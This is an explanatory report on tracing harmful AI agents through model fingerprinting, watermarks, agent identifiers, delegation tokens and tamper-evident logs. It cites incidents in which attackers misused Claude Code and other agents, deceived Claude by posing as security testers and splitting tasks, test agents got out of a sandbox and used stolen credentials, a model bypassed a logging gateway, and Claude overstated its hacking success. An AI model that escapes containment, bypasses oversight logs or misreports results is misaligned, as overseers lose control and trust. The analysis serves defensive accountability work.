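An amateur who attacked at least 14 companies ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a server he had broken into, and the server's owner copied his working directory before cleaning the machine. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 recovered sessions, in which the models were identified as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The sessions also contained his prompts, many as vague as "recon this". Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that he asked Claude to edit a résumé with his full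 name on it and later confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers concluded that he was a young man in Addis Ababa.

The attacker used a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer. He broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied it two weeks later, and the logs indicate that both men went on using the same installation. If the copy kept the developer's login, as seems likely, Anthropic's records would have tied the attacks to the developer's account. An investigator who correctly identified the agent, the model and the account could then have accused the developer, who was himself a victim.

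Cairn is an open-source harness that coordinates several agents working towards a goal. Its control panels are web pages, which some operators leave unprotected. In *Inside Cairn*, Snorre Fagerland (2026) found more than 20 exposed panels that looked malicious, along with others that belonged to legitimate security testers. Shared language, targets and instructions linked 14 of the panels, with over 1,100 attack projects, to one Chinese-speaking group or person.

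*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the operator's campaign targeted more than 1,200 sites and breached over 100 companies, with model use costing about $5,000. Reuters identified the victims from the same control panels, but nobody has named the operator. Even with access to the panels, the investigators could say only that the campaign appeared to use a mixture of DeepSeek, a Chinese model family, and Claude Code.

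Recognising Cairn doesn't narrow down the suspects much either, because anyone can download it. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, reports at least three separate groups of attackers using it.

### Fingerprinting a model

If investigators find no harness files, they can try to infer the model from fingerprints in its output. These are unintended patterns, such as a preference for certain words, a way of laying out code or a typical wording for refusals. To build a fingerprinting tool, researchers collect many outputs from known models and train a classifier (a program that sorts examples into categories) to tell the models apart. When given an unknown text, the classifier returns the closest match with a score.

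Identifying a model from its responses works best when the investigator can ask the questions. In *LLMmap* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese sent chosen questions to applications built on language models and compared the answers. They identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight exchanges. A victim reading old logs has only the commands that an agent sent for its own purposes, many of which any model would have written the same way. A honeypot that gets an agent to answer questions comes closer to the conditions of the *LLMmap* tests.

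A classifier can also identify only the models its makers have collected. OpenAI's unreleased research prototype, for example, wouldn't have been in anyone else's collection, so an outside classifier would have had to return "unknown" or the nearest relative. That relative might well have been another OpenAI model, which would have been wrong but still pointed to the right company. It could equally have been an open-weight model trained on OpenAI's outputs.

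### Watermarking text

A watermark is a signal that the model host puts into the output deliberately. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues set out the best-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually have several reasonable choices for the next one. The watermark works as follows:

1. Before each token, the host's software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
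2. It slightly raises the chance of the model picking a green token. If "server" is green and "machine" is red, and either would fit, the model picks "server" more often than it otherwise would.
3. A detector with the key rebuilds the lists for a suspect text and counts the green tokens.

Without the watermark, the share of green tokens should be close to the green list's share of the vocabulary, written γ. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the detector calculates

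z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The z-score measures how far the number of green tokens is above what chance would give, in standard deviations. If half the vocabulary is green, a 100-token text would have about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. If the detector finds 70, then z = (70 − 50) / 5 = 4. Text without the watermark would score that high only about once in 25,000 times.

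The watermark is much harder to detect in short text. In a command of 20 tokens, the same share of green gives 14 green tokens and a z of only about 1.8. That would happen by chance about once in 17 times, far too often to support an accusation. An investigator can pool many commands, but commands leave the model little choice of wording, so the watermark can affect few of the tokens. It is easier to detect in the phishing emails or long reports that an agent writes.

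The victim can't test the text for a watermark without the key or the help of whoever holds it. The victim would have to guess which hosts to ask, and a negative result from one host doesn't rule out the others. Rewriting the text also weakens the watermark, and whoever runs an open-weight model can choose not to add one.

### Watermarking actions and reading traffic

Agents leave more actions than prose, so some researchers watermark the agent's choice of action instead. *Agent Guide* (Huang et al., 2025) makes an agent more likely to choose certain behaviours when it has several reasonable options, such as bookmarking a post or commenting on it, without changing how it carries them out. The method then tests for this bias over many rounds with the same kind of z statistic. In a social media simulation with a range of agent personalities, it detected the watermark with a low false-positive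 rate.

That setting is favorable because a social media agent can bookmark or comment with equal success. An intruder with one working password has fewer equally good options, and the victim sees only the steps that touched its own systems. *AgentMark* (2026) addresses part of this problem by hiding an identifier of several bits in an agent's planning decisions. Its tests recovered the identifier from incomplete logs in tool-use, social and simulated physical environments. Such an identifier could in principle point to an account as well as a model, which no fingerprint can do, but the operator or host must install it beforehand.

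Network traffic can also help identify an agent. Encryption hides what an agent and its user send each other, but not the size and timing of the data packets, which differ between agents because they call their tools in different patterns. Zhang and colleagues, in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025), trained a system called AgentPrint on this traffic. It identified agents with an F1 score of 0.866 out of 1, a measure that accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications.

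The test conditions limit how far these results apply to a victim. AgentPrint analyses traffic between the user and the agent, which an employer or internet provider might see. Hugging Face saw only the agents' traffic that reached it through other people's servers. AgentPrint also identifies the agent product rather than the underlying model, which two products can share.

### What a model's name is worth

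Investigators can sometimes name a model with confidence, as they did in the 14-company case because they had the session logs. An identification based only on the victim's evidence is much weaker, since none of the accuracy figures above come from commands recovered after a real intrusion. The methods generally work well on long, unaltered output from known models and become less accurate as the text gets shorter or is edited. A determined attacker can also imitate another model's typical behaviour or plant misleading files, so a fingerprint is least reliable when someone has a motive to frame a rival.

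Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is running it. Its cases include criminals, a state espionage operator, and a hacktivist using stolen API keys (the credentials that let software call a hosted model). All of them sustained campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

Correctly identifying the model narrows the list of hosts to ask, but it doesn't identify the account behind the agent. If only the developer offers the model, there is one company to ask. There are several if cloud companies host it too, and there may be none if the attacker runs a downloaded copy.

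## Identifiers that agents carry

An agent identifier is a verifiable label that an agent presents to the systems it deals with. It links the agent to an instance (one copy of the agent working for one user), to an operator, or to both. The affected party could use an identifier to learn the name of an organization that can switch the agent off, whereas it can only guess at the model from a fingerprint.

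An agent's label has to be verifiable because anyone can type a name into a web request. Several labels that investigators already use either can't be verified or identify something other than the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that internet users can share an IP address, and that an API key works with only one service, so investigators can't use it to connect an agent's activity across several victims.

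| Label | What it identifies | Why it isn't an agent identifier |
|---|---|---|
| IP address | A connection to the internet | Many customers may share it, and it can change |
| API key | An account with one service | Other services can't use it to recognise the same agent |
| User-agent string (text that a browser or program sends with each web request) | The software a visitor claims to use | Anyone can copy it |
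| Model name | A model | Every agent running on the model has the same one |

### Instances, owners and authority

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an ID for each instance of an AI system, similar to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance and incident records. The ID would contain an identifier with two parts, one shared by all instances of the system and one unique to the instance. It would also contain or link to information such as the developer's documentation, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created.

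The links between agents would help when one task starts several agents. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates sub-agents at several model hosts. The phone company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police might be able to do this by tracing IP addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

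An ID also has to be hard to fake. Someone could alter it in transit, invent one and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against the first, and the issuer's digital signature exposes the second. The last is harder to prevent, because the issuer has to tie the ID to each thing the agent sends. Even a genuine ID may contain wrong or outdated information.

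An instance number alone wouldn't give the hinge supplier anyone to complain to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* therefore treats identity binding as a separate step, in which someone checks the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. The link doesn't have to be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, for example, but finding the owner requires access to a register.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a website should be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted what it is doing. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that without such verification, agents often log in as their users, so a site's records show the user doing everything and an investigator can't separate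 the person's actions from the agent's. South calls this impersonation and recommends delegation instead, in which the agent presents its own identity alongside the user's.

### A signed web request

Web Bot Auth is a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It lets an agent's software sign web requests, so that a site can recognise the platform behind the agent whatever address the request comes from. In the hinge case, the software company that runs the harness would use it as follows:

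1. The company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a key directory, a file at a standard location on its own website.
2. Each time the agent requests a page, the harness uses the private key to sign a few details, including the supplier's web address and the time. It sends the signature with the request, along with the location of the key directory.
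3. The supplier's server fetches the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the signed details or used a different private key.
4. The server confirms that the signature covers its own address and hasn't expired. It then decides whether to admit the agent, slow it down or refuse it.

This is what the supplier might find in one request, with invented values and simplified labels:

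| Part of the signed request | Sample value | What the supplier learns |
|---|---|---|
| Intended site | hinge-supplier.example | Nobody copied the signature from a request to another site |
| Key directory | agents.software-company.example | Whom to contact |
| Key number | K-71 | Which of the company's keys to check against |
| Created | Sunday, 23:14:05 | When the harness signed the request |
| Expires | Sunday, 23:19:05 | A copied signature stops working after five minutes |
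| Signature | A long string of characters | Someone with the company's private key signed these details |

An investigator would know from the signature that the request came from the software company's platform, and when. Without a signature, the supplier would need the cloud company that rents out the servers to say whose platform sent the request.

The supplier still wouldn't know the furniture maker's name, which model the agent used, or the account with the model host. Web Bot Auth authenticates the platform, which runs agents for hundreds of clients. The software company would have to look up which client's agent was checking hinge prices at 23:14, unless it had given each client a separate key.

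### A delegation token

The design by South and colleagues comes closer to identifying the furniture maker. It extends OAuth 2.0, the protocol that people use to let a calendar app read their flight bookings, and OpenID Connect, which adds a way to confirm who the person is. The design uses three tokens, which are small signed records. One describes the user, one describes the agent, and the delegation token connects them.

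1. A purchasing manager at the furniture maker logs in to an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that confirms people's identities to other sites. The provider issues her user token.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets its own token. The agent's vendor could do this automatically when she sets the agent up.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
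4. The agent presents the tokens to the supplier. The supplier checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the permission, and compares what the agent is asking for with what the token allows.

In readable form, the delegation token might look like this:

```
User:        purchasing manager, Furniture Maker Ltd
Agent:       hinge-buyer, instance 4412
Goal:        find the cheapest 40 mm brass hinges
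Scope:       read prices, at most once a minute;
             place orders up to 500 euros
Expires:     Monday, 18:00
Revocation:  check with the OpenID provider
Signature:   made with the purchasing manager's private key
```

A real token could contain coded references to the user and agent tokens instead of their names. By following those references, the supplier would learn which company to call. It could also see that several hundred price checks a second went far beyond the agent's permission, which suggests a fault rather than a reckless instruction. Its server could have refused the extra requests automatically. If the software company recorded the instance number beside its model calls, the two sides would have the shared reference that the hinge case lacked.

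The OpenID Foundation's paper describes a simpler version, in which a single access token has one field for the user and another for the agent. Either version works best when the agent connects through an interface made for software. South notes that agents clicking through ordinary web pages bypass such controls, and that their actions are nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

Authority is also harder to trace through longer chains of agents. Suppose the furniture maker's agent asks a freight company's agent for a delivery quote, and that agent asks a third one to query the supplier. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, no standard ready for everyday use lets every server in such a chain trace the authority back to the original person. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes checking the whole chain and preventing agents from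 passing on more permission than they have. This would work only if every company in the chain adopted it.

### What deployed agents do

Few agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that 7 of their 30 agents published both a stable user-agent string and the IP addresses they used, so a site could check one against the other. Six used strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like a person's. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. These figures come from public documents and correspondence with developers, not from tests of what the agents sent.

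Some of this resemblance is probably unintended. Many browsing agents run on Chromium, the open-source software underneath Chrome, and so send the same generic string as a person's browser. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) recorded the requests of nine coding agents and found that GitHub Copilot's carried Chromium-style strings. In other cases the resemblance is a selling point. The company Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human" and gets past systems that block bots.

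Voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth can help a site recognise well-behaved agents and let them in, but they can't help it find agents that don't identify themselves. *FP-Agent* (2026), a paper on detecting browsing agents, concludes that these systems are ineffective because of this gap. That conclusion is too harsh for a site that only wants to let well-behaved agents in.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

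Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that can shop for its user. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and later sued. In March 2026 a court temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*, it found that Amazon was unlikely to prove the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that in the court's view the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling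 in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Lifting the ban did not end the lawsuit.

Rijo concludes that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar this traffic. That goes further than the ruling, which concerned a temporary ban and whether Amazon was likely to win under particular laws. The court lifted an order against Perplexity but did not order Amazon to admit agents, and Amazon can still try to block them by technical means. The ruling makes it harder for a website to use hacking law to force an agent to identify itself. It also makes the user's identity more important, because if the user is the one accessing the site, a signature that names only Perplexity leaves out the party that matters under the court's reasoning.

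### Where the standards stand

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents that lists traceable identity as one of ten principles. Under this principle, each agent should have a unique, verifiable identifier and credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot pass on. This is meant to let others verify whom they are dealing with, to make actions attributable afterwards, and to help people intervene when an agent causes harm.

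The companion report recommends that companies building agents create the system for issuing credentials, that operators manage the credentials, and that cloud companies tie them to particular machines. It leaves organizations to decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session in which a user authorized it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026. That year, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how established principles of identification, authentication and authorization can apply to agents. A concept paper proposes a project and comes well before a finished standard. China is developing national standards for agents' identity codes and credentials, and its internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up who developed an agent.

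Neither the Singapore principle nor the NIST paper requires anyone to give an agent an identifier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2025 that it was too early to say whether such systems would be effective or practical at scale. The 2026 documents show more agreement on the goal but add little evidence from real incidents.

### The argument for requiring identifiers

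The case for making identifiers compulsory rests on three premises:

1. Counterparties, meaning the sites, companies and people that agents deal with, can demand an identifier before letting an agent act.
2. The identifier leads to an organization that can answer for the agent.
3. A harmful agent will either carry an identifier or stand out because it lacks one.

If all three are true, a counterparty could trace a harmful agent or turn it away at the door.

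Some counterparties can clearly demand an ID. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues suggest that banks could ask for one before a large transfer, and phone companies before connecting a call. Other services could limit what a visitor without an ID can do. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, is a precedent. It became normal without a central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

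An ordinary website is less able to demand an agent's identifier, because it must first recognise that the visitor is an agent. Its owner may also not want to demand one. The hinge supplier, for example, would probably prefer an order from an anonymous agent to no order. The first premise is sound for banks and for interfaces built for agents, but doubtful for most of the web.

The second premise depends on how carefully someone checks the organization behind the identifier. A Web Bot Auth signature can be traced to whoever controls the key directory, and anyone can register a web domain. The OpenID Foundation's paper describes a worse case in the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to tools. The protocol's automatic registration feature lets a program obtain credentials without any link to a real developer or organization.

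Certifiers don't always do the checks they are paid to do. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without. An identifier scheme with lax issuers could similarly attract the operators who most need to look respectable.

### Four harmful agents

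The third premise is the hardest to defend, and how well it holds depends on the kind of agent.

The hinge agent is faulty but not deceptive. The furniture maker has no reason to hide, so its agent would carry an identifier if the platform provided one. The supplier could then get the agent switched off on Sunday night. But an agent that needs prices every few milliseconds may write a small script to fetch them, and the script's requests will be unsigned unless the harness signs everything that leaves the machine.

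A hijacked agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted, perhaps in a web page. Its identifier is still genuine, but it leads to an operator who intended no harm, and the person who planted the instructions has no identifier. Anyone who relies on the identifier alone will blame the wrong party. The identifier is still valuable because the operator can stop the agent and may have a transcript containing the planted text. An instance number also lets the operator shut down one compromised agent without shutting down the others.

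Identifiers work much less well for agents that leave a test environment. In July 2026 OpenAI's test agents were not supposed to reach the internet, so OpenAI had no reason to give them an identifier for outside websites. They also worked through an application on someone else's server and used stolen credentials. A signature from OpenAI's harness would not have reached Hugging Face, because the hijacked server sent new requests of its own. OpenAI had been signing ChatGPT Agent's requests since the previous year, but this did not help Hugging Face.

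Lacking an identifier didn't make those agents stand out either, since most legitimate visitors to Hugging Face had none. Their behaviour eventually exposed them. A developer could reduce the problem by making its test harnesses sign all traffic by default, which would at least label any requests that reached a victim directly.

A criminal can run a downloaded model, leave out the identifier and make the agent look like a person using a browser. A missing identifier would be suspicious only on a service that bars people or makes them prove they are human. Criminals can also steal an identifier. In the 14-company case, an identifier attached to the stolen copy of Claude Code would have strengthened the false trail to the software developer.

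The third premise therefore holds for the large group of agents whose operators mean well and whose requests take the expected route. Requiring identifiers can also limit harm without attributing it. If the supplier had limited unidentified visitors to one price check a second, its ordering system would have stayed up, whoever owned the agent. This supports the narrower policy in *IDs for AI Systems*, which recommends limited experiments focused on consequential actions, such as financial transactions, and continued access for agents without IDs.

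### Privacy, theft, cost and exclusion

An identifier that works across many sites lets those sites track the agent, and through it the user, much as advertising cookies do. The OpenID provider would see more, because it takes part in every login. Losing anonymity could also endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. Defenders of identifiers reply that an agent can use a different pseudonym at each site, or prove a single fact, such as its permission to buy, without revealing its user's identity. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's real name and release it only for good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

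These protections work, but they make it harder for investigators to link incidents to the same agent. If the furniture maker's agent had a different pseudonym at each of five suppliers, the suppliers couldn't tell by comparing records that the same agent had slowed them all down. They would need the intermediary to make the connection. That seems an acceptable tradeoff for protecting ordinary users, provided the intermediary answers quickly when something has gone wrong.

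Theft is a more serious objection. A stolen identifier is worse than none because it makes an unsolved attack appear solved. The usual reply is that credentials can expire within minutes or work only on one machine, and *AI Identity* describes vaults that keep the real credential away from the agent. These measures make stolen credentials less useful elsewhere, but they don't help when the intruder controls the machine where the agent legitimately runs.

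Cancelling a stolen credential can also be slow. In some designs, an agent can pass a reduced permission to another agent without contacting the issuer, and South describes withdrawing such permissions along a whole chain as a largely unsolved problem. Capping the number of times a credential can be used partly helps, because it limits what a thief can do before anyone notices. Investigators should treat an identifier as a lead and confirm it against the model host's records before accusing anyone.

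Requiring agents to carry identifiers costs money and inconveniences users, who may have to authorize an agent separately at each service. People who see too many permission requests start approving them without reading. South and colleagues reply that their design reuses login systems that companies already run, and that vendors could register agents in the background. They admit that skipping the repeated logins would weaken the checks on whether a token is current. Restricting the requirement to payments and other consequential actions is a better answer, because most requests would then need no extra step.

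Small operators could lose the most. Someone who runs an agent at home has no platform to issue an identifier, and websites that accept identifiers from only a few large companies would shut that person out or push them to use one of those companies' services. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a service that automated the certificates websites need for HTTPS. Automatic issuing would solve most of the access problem, but a certificate that anyone can get in seconds shows only that the holder controls a key or a web address. Checking the holder's identity as well would bring back some of the cost and delay. A reasonable compromise would let agents with automatic identifiers browse and make small purchases, and require a verified owner only where an agent could do serious damage.

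## Logs and how organizations can match them

An identifier is a label, useful to investigators only if someone has kept a record of it. Software writes that record in a log, a stored list of events that people can search later. Monitoring, by contrast, means watching events as they happen so that someone can intervene. At OpenAI, for example, a monitoring tool flagged a network scan on 27 June, and METR later studied the transcripts, which are logs.

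### What a useful log holds

A useful log connects what an agent did inside its operator's systems to something an outsider could have seen. For the hinge agent, it might contain the following:

| Field | Sample entry | What it helps an investigator do |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | hinge-buyer, 4412 | Separate this agent from other clients' agents |
| Model version | Model requested and model that answered | Work out which host to ask |
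| Prompts | "Find the cheapest 40 mm brass hinges" | Check what the operator asked for |
| Tool calls | Open a web page, with its address | See what the agent tried to do |
| Results | A price list, or an error | See whether it succeeded |
| Outgoing connections | hinge-supplier.example | Find the same request in the supplier's log |
| Credentials used | Hash of the trade account's password | Link the session to an account at the supplier |
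| Time | Sunday, 23:14:05 UTC | Narrow the search |
| Handoffs | Agent 4413 took over the price checks | Find the other sessions |

A hash is a short value calculated from a piece of data, and it changes if the data changes. The log should hold a hash of each credential instead of the credential itself, because attackers would want to steal a log full of working passwords. Two organizations can compare hashes of a long random key without showing each other the key. Short passwords need more care, because someone who has the hash could guess passwords and test each guess against it.

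Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, observe that agents pass instructions and credentials to one another along chains that rarely have any cryptographic check. These handoffs are easy to overlook, and a log that covers only the first agent won't show what happened after the first one.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) lists further log fields from the compliance literature, including the person who authorized the action and whether the operator's policy allowed it. The same literature advises writing each record when the event occurs, not at the end of the job. This matters with agents because a model may be wrong about what it did when asked later.

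OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for such fields so that different companies' tools can read each other's logs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the agent's ID, name and version, the conversation, and both the model requested and the model that answered. But its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the arguments and results of a tool call optional, and advises against capturing prompts and outputs by default. Without those details, the log would show that the hinge agent used its web tool at 23:14 but not which site it visited, unless another part of the system recorded the connection.

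Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds a similar gap in an IETF draft on agent identity. The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. Both the draft and the OpenTelemetry conventions may still change. The conventions were still marked "Development" in August 2026 and had no official release (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*).

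### Following a request between services

Even within one company, an agent's request may pass through several services, each with its own log. A trace identifier is a random number that travels with the request so that investigators can join those logs. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard that OpenTelemetry uses by default, defines how to send it. At the software company that runs the hinge agent, it would work like this:

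1. The harness starts a price check and creates a trace ID of 32 characters.
2. It asks the company's browsing service to open a page. The request carries the trace ID and a number for the harness's own step.
3. The browsing service logs both, gives its own step a new number, and passes the trace ID on to the gateway that handles outgoing traffic.
4. An investigator later searches every log for the trace ID and uses the step numbers to put the records in order.

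| Service | Trace ID | Step | Previous step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 4bf9… | A1 | None | Check the hinge price |
| Browsing service | 4bf9… | B7 | A1 | Open the supplier's price page |
| Outgoing gateway | 4bf9… | C3 | B7 | Connect to hinge-supplier.example |

A trace usually ends at the organization's edge, partly by design. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* suggests not sending trace IDs to outside services, because they may reveal how a company's systems fit together. It also suggests ignoring IDs from untrusted senders, who could forge them. The supplier therefore either receives no trace ID or discards it. The same can happen between the harness and the model host, so their logs may have no ID in common either.

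Logs within a single company have gaps too. Recording every request is expensive, so some systems keep only a sample, such as one trace in 100. Scripts that the agent writes for itself may lack the trace ID, as they may lack a signature.

A separate reference number for outside use would avoid most of these problems at the network boundary. The gateway could attach a random number to each outgoing request and keep a private table linking that number to the internal trace. The supplier would only have to log the number. A Web Bot Auth signature could serve much the same purpose, since both sides can store it.

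### What a hash chain proves

A log is weak evidence if its owner can quietly edit it. Tamper-evident logging makes edits detectable by calculating each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash. The example below uses a toy rule you can check by hand: multiply the previous hash by 3, add the number of hinges ordered, and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Action | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
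|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 40 hinges | 0 | 3 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | Order 250 hinges | 40 | 3 × 40 + 250 = 370 | 70 |
| 3 | Order 15 hinges | 70 | 3 × 70 + 15 = 225 | 25 |

Suppose someone at the furniture maker tries to hide the large order by changing 250 to 25. The second hash should now be 45, but the log still has 70, so anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. If the forger also recalculates the second and third hashes, the chain becomes consistent again but ends in 50 instead of 25. An outsider can detect this only with a copy of the original final hash. The same is true if the forger deletes the third entry, which leaves a valid chain ending in 70.

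Real systems use much longer hashes, so that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same hash, but they still need the outside copy. Kodathala (2026) concedes in *aiAuthZ* that someone with enough access could rewrite its whole audit log, and that only a final hash stored elsewhere would expose this. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator runs the tamper-evident log. A public timestamping service can hold the final hash without seeing the log.

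Adding a secret key to the calculation helps against intruders. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 trials in which researchers edited, deleted, reordered or forged entries in such a log, and the check detected the tampering every time. But the simulated attacker didn't have the key. An operator has the key to its own log, so the check gives little protection against a dishonest operator.

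A hash chain also can't show that an entry was never written. If the agent orders another 500 hinges through a route the logger doesn't cover, the chain still reads 40, 70, 25 and passes every check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident log, excludes completeness from its goals. Kodathala saw this problem in tests where agents kept their built-in tools alongside a gateway meant to control and log their actions. The model bypassed the gateway by using the built-in tools for the sensitive action.

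Finding missing entries requires a second record that the agent and its harness don't control. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a separate program that keeps a ledger of every request from the harness to the model and every reply, then compares it with the harness's own log. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and anything that appears only in the log was invented or rewritten. Zhao reports that a hash chain over the harness's log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while the ledger caught all 28. The ledger can show only what the model and harness sent each other, not whether the model's statements were true.

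A model host already has much of what such a ledger would contain, so its records are a good check on an operator's. This check isn't available when one company is both host and operator, as OpenAI was in July.

### Matching a victim's log to an operator's

Without a shared reference number, investigators have to match records by their contents. In a hypothetical case, someone uses a stock clerk's login to copy a tile importer's price list. The importer's log gives the time (23:14:05 on a Sunday), the website that received the request, and the clerk's login. The source address can be traced only to a software company that runs agents for hundreds of clients.

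The software company searches its own outgoing traffic, which averages 500 requests a second. The table shows how many requests remain after each step, first with good records and then with poor ones:

| Search so far | Exact clocks, site names logged | Clocks up to two minutes apart, only shared addresses logged |
|---|---|---|
| All of Sunday | 43,200,000 | 43,200,000 |
| Matching time | 500 | 120,000 |
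| Matching destination | 3 | 2,400 |
| Matching login | 1 | 4, all from one session |

**Time.** The company has to search only one second of traffic if both clocks are exact, but four minutes, or 120,000 requests, if they could differ by two minutes in either direction. The gaps between requests can narrow the search, because a slow clock shifts every recorded time by about the same amount and leaves the gaps almost unchanged. If the importer recorded three requests with gaps of 4 and 19 seconds, the company can look for the same gaps.

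Thousands of websites may share a network address because many site owners use the same delivery service. If the company logged only destination addresses, it can't separate requests to the importer from requests to the other sites.

In the case with poor records, the company can narrow the search by **credential**, because few other requests would contain the same login. But the gateway often can't read logins inside encrypted traffic, so this works only if the harness recorded them. Otherwise the company is left with 2,400 requests from perhaps dozens of clients.

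The importer and the company can both protect their data during the search. The importer sends the time, the site and a keyed hash of the login, and the company says only whether it found a match.

A distinctive file can be an even better link between logs than a login. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent emails a document to someone outside its company. An authorization server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logs the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. All three entries contain the same recipient and attachment hash, so matching them hardly depends on the clocks.

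In Zhao's case, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, someone may have removed the entry, or a person may have used the same account, so Zhao is right to leave the sender undecided. Similarly, in the importer's case, finding the clerk's login in an agent's session would show that the agent used it, but not how the agent got it or whether the client asked for this.

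### What a model host can see: the November 2025 espionage case

A model host can connect events that individual victims would see as unrelated. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and split the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with authorities.

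The evidence that Anthropic gives varies a great deal between its main claims:

| Claim | Evidence given |
|---|---|
| Attackers used Claude against about 30 organizations | Claude usage, and an investigation that confirmed a handful of successful intrusions |
| AI did 80–90% of the tactical work | The speed, volume and pattern of requests |
| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | None |

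Anthropic is well placed to make the first claim, because it could see the accounts and what their users asked Claude to do. The second is plausible, because several operations a second is too fast for a person typing commands. But it is imprecise, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the percentage of the work done by AI.

Readers have to take the third claim on trust. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the company made the attribution with "high confidence", but the report does not state the basis for it. The rate of requests can't reveal a nationality or an employer. Anthropic may have had good evidence from account details or governments, but outsiders can't assess it because Anthropic doesn't describe it.

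Critics also objected, fairly, that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. Organizations that Anthropic hadn't contacted couldn't check their logs for the same attackers, and other model hosts couldn't check their user accounts. The attackers mostly used open-source tools, so lists of malicious files might not have helped much, but network addresses could have. Anthropic did share information privately with affected organizations and industry partners, which may have protected the most likely victims, but it didn't give the public a way to test its account of the attack.

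The case also shows why a host needs the victims' logs. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, and Claude often overstated its success, sometimes claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. A host that relied on the transcript alone could therefore tell a company that it had been breached when the attack had failed.

### How long to keep logs

Investigators often need old logs. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 described activity on Hugging Face's site from three months earlier. If the only records had been logs kept for only 30 days, they would have been gone two months before the report was published.

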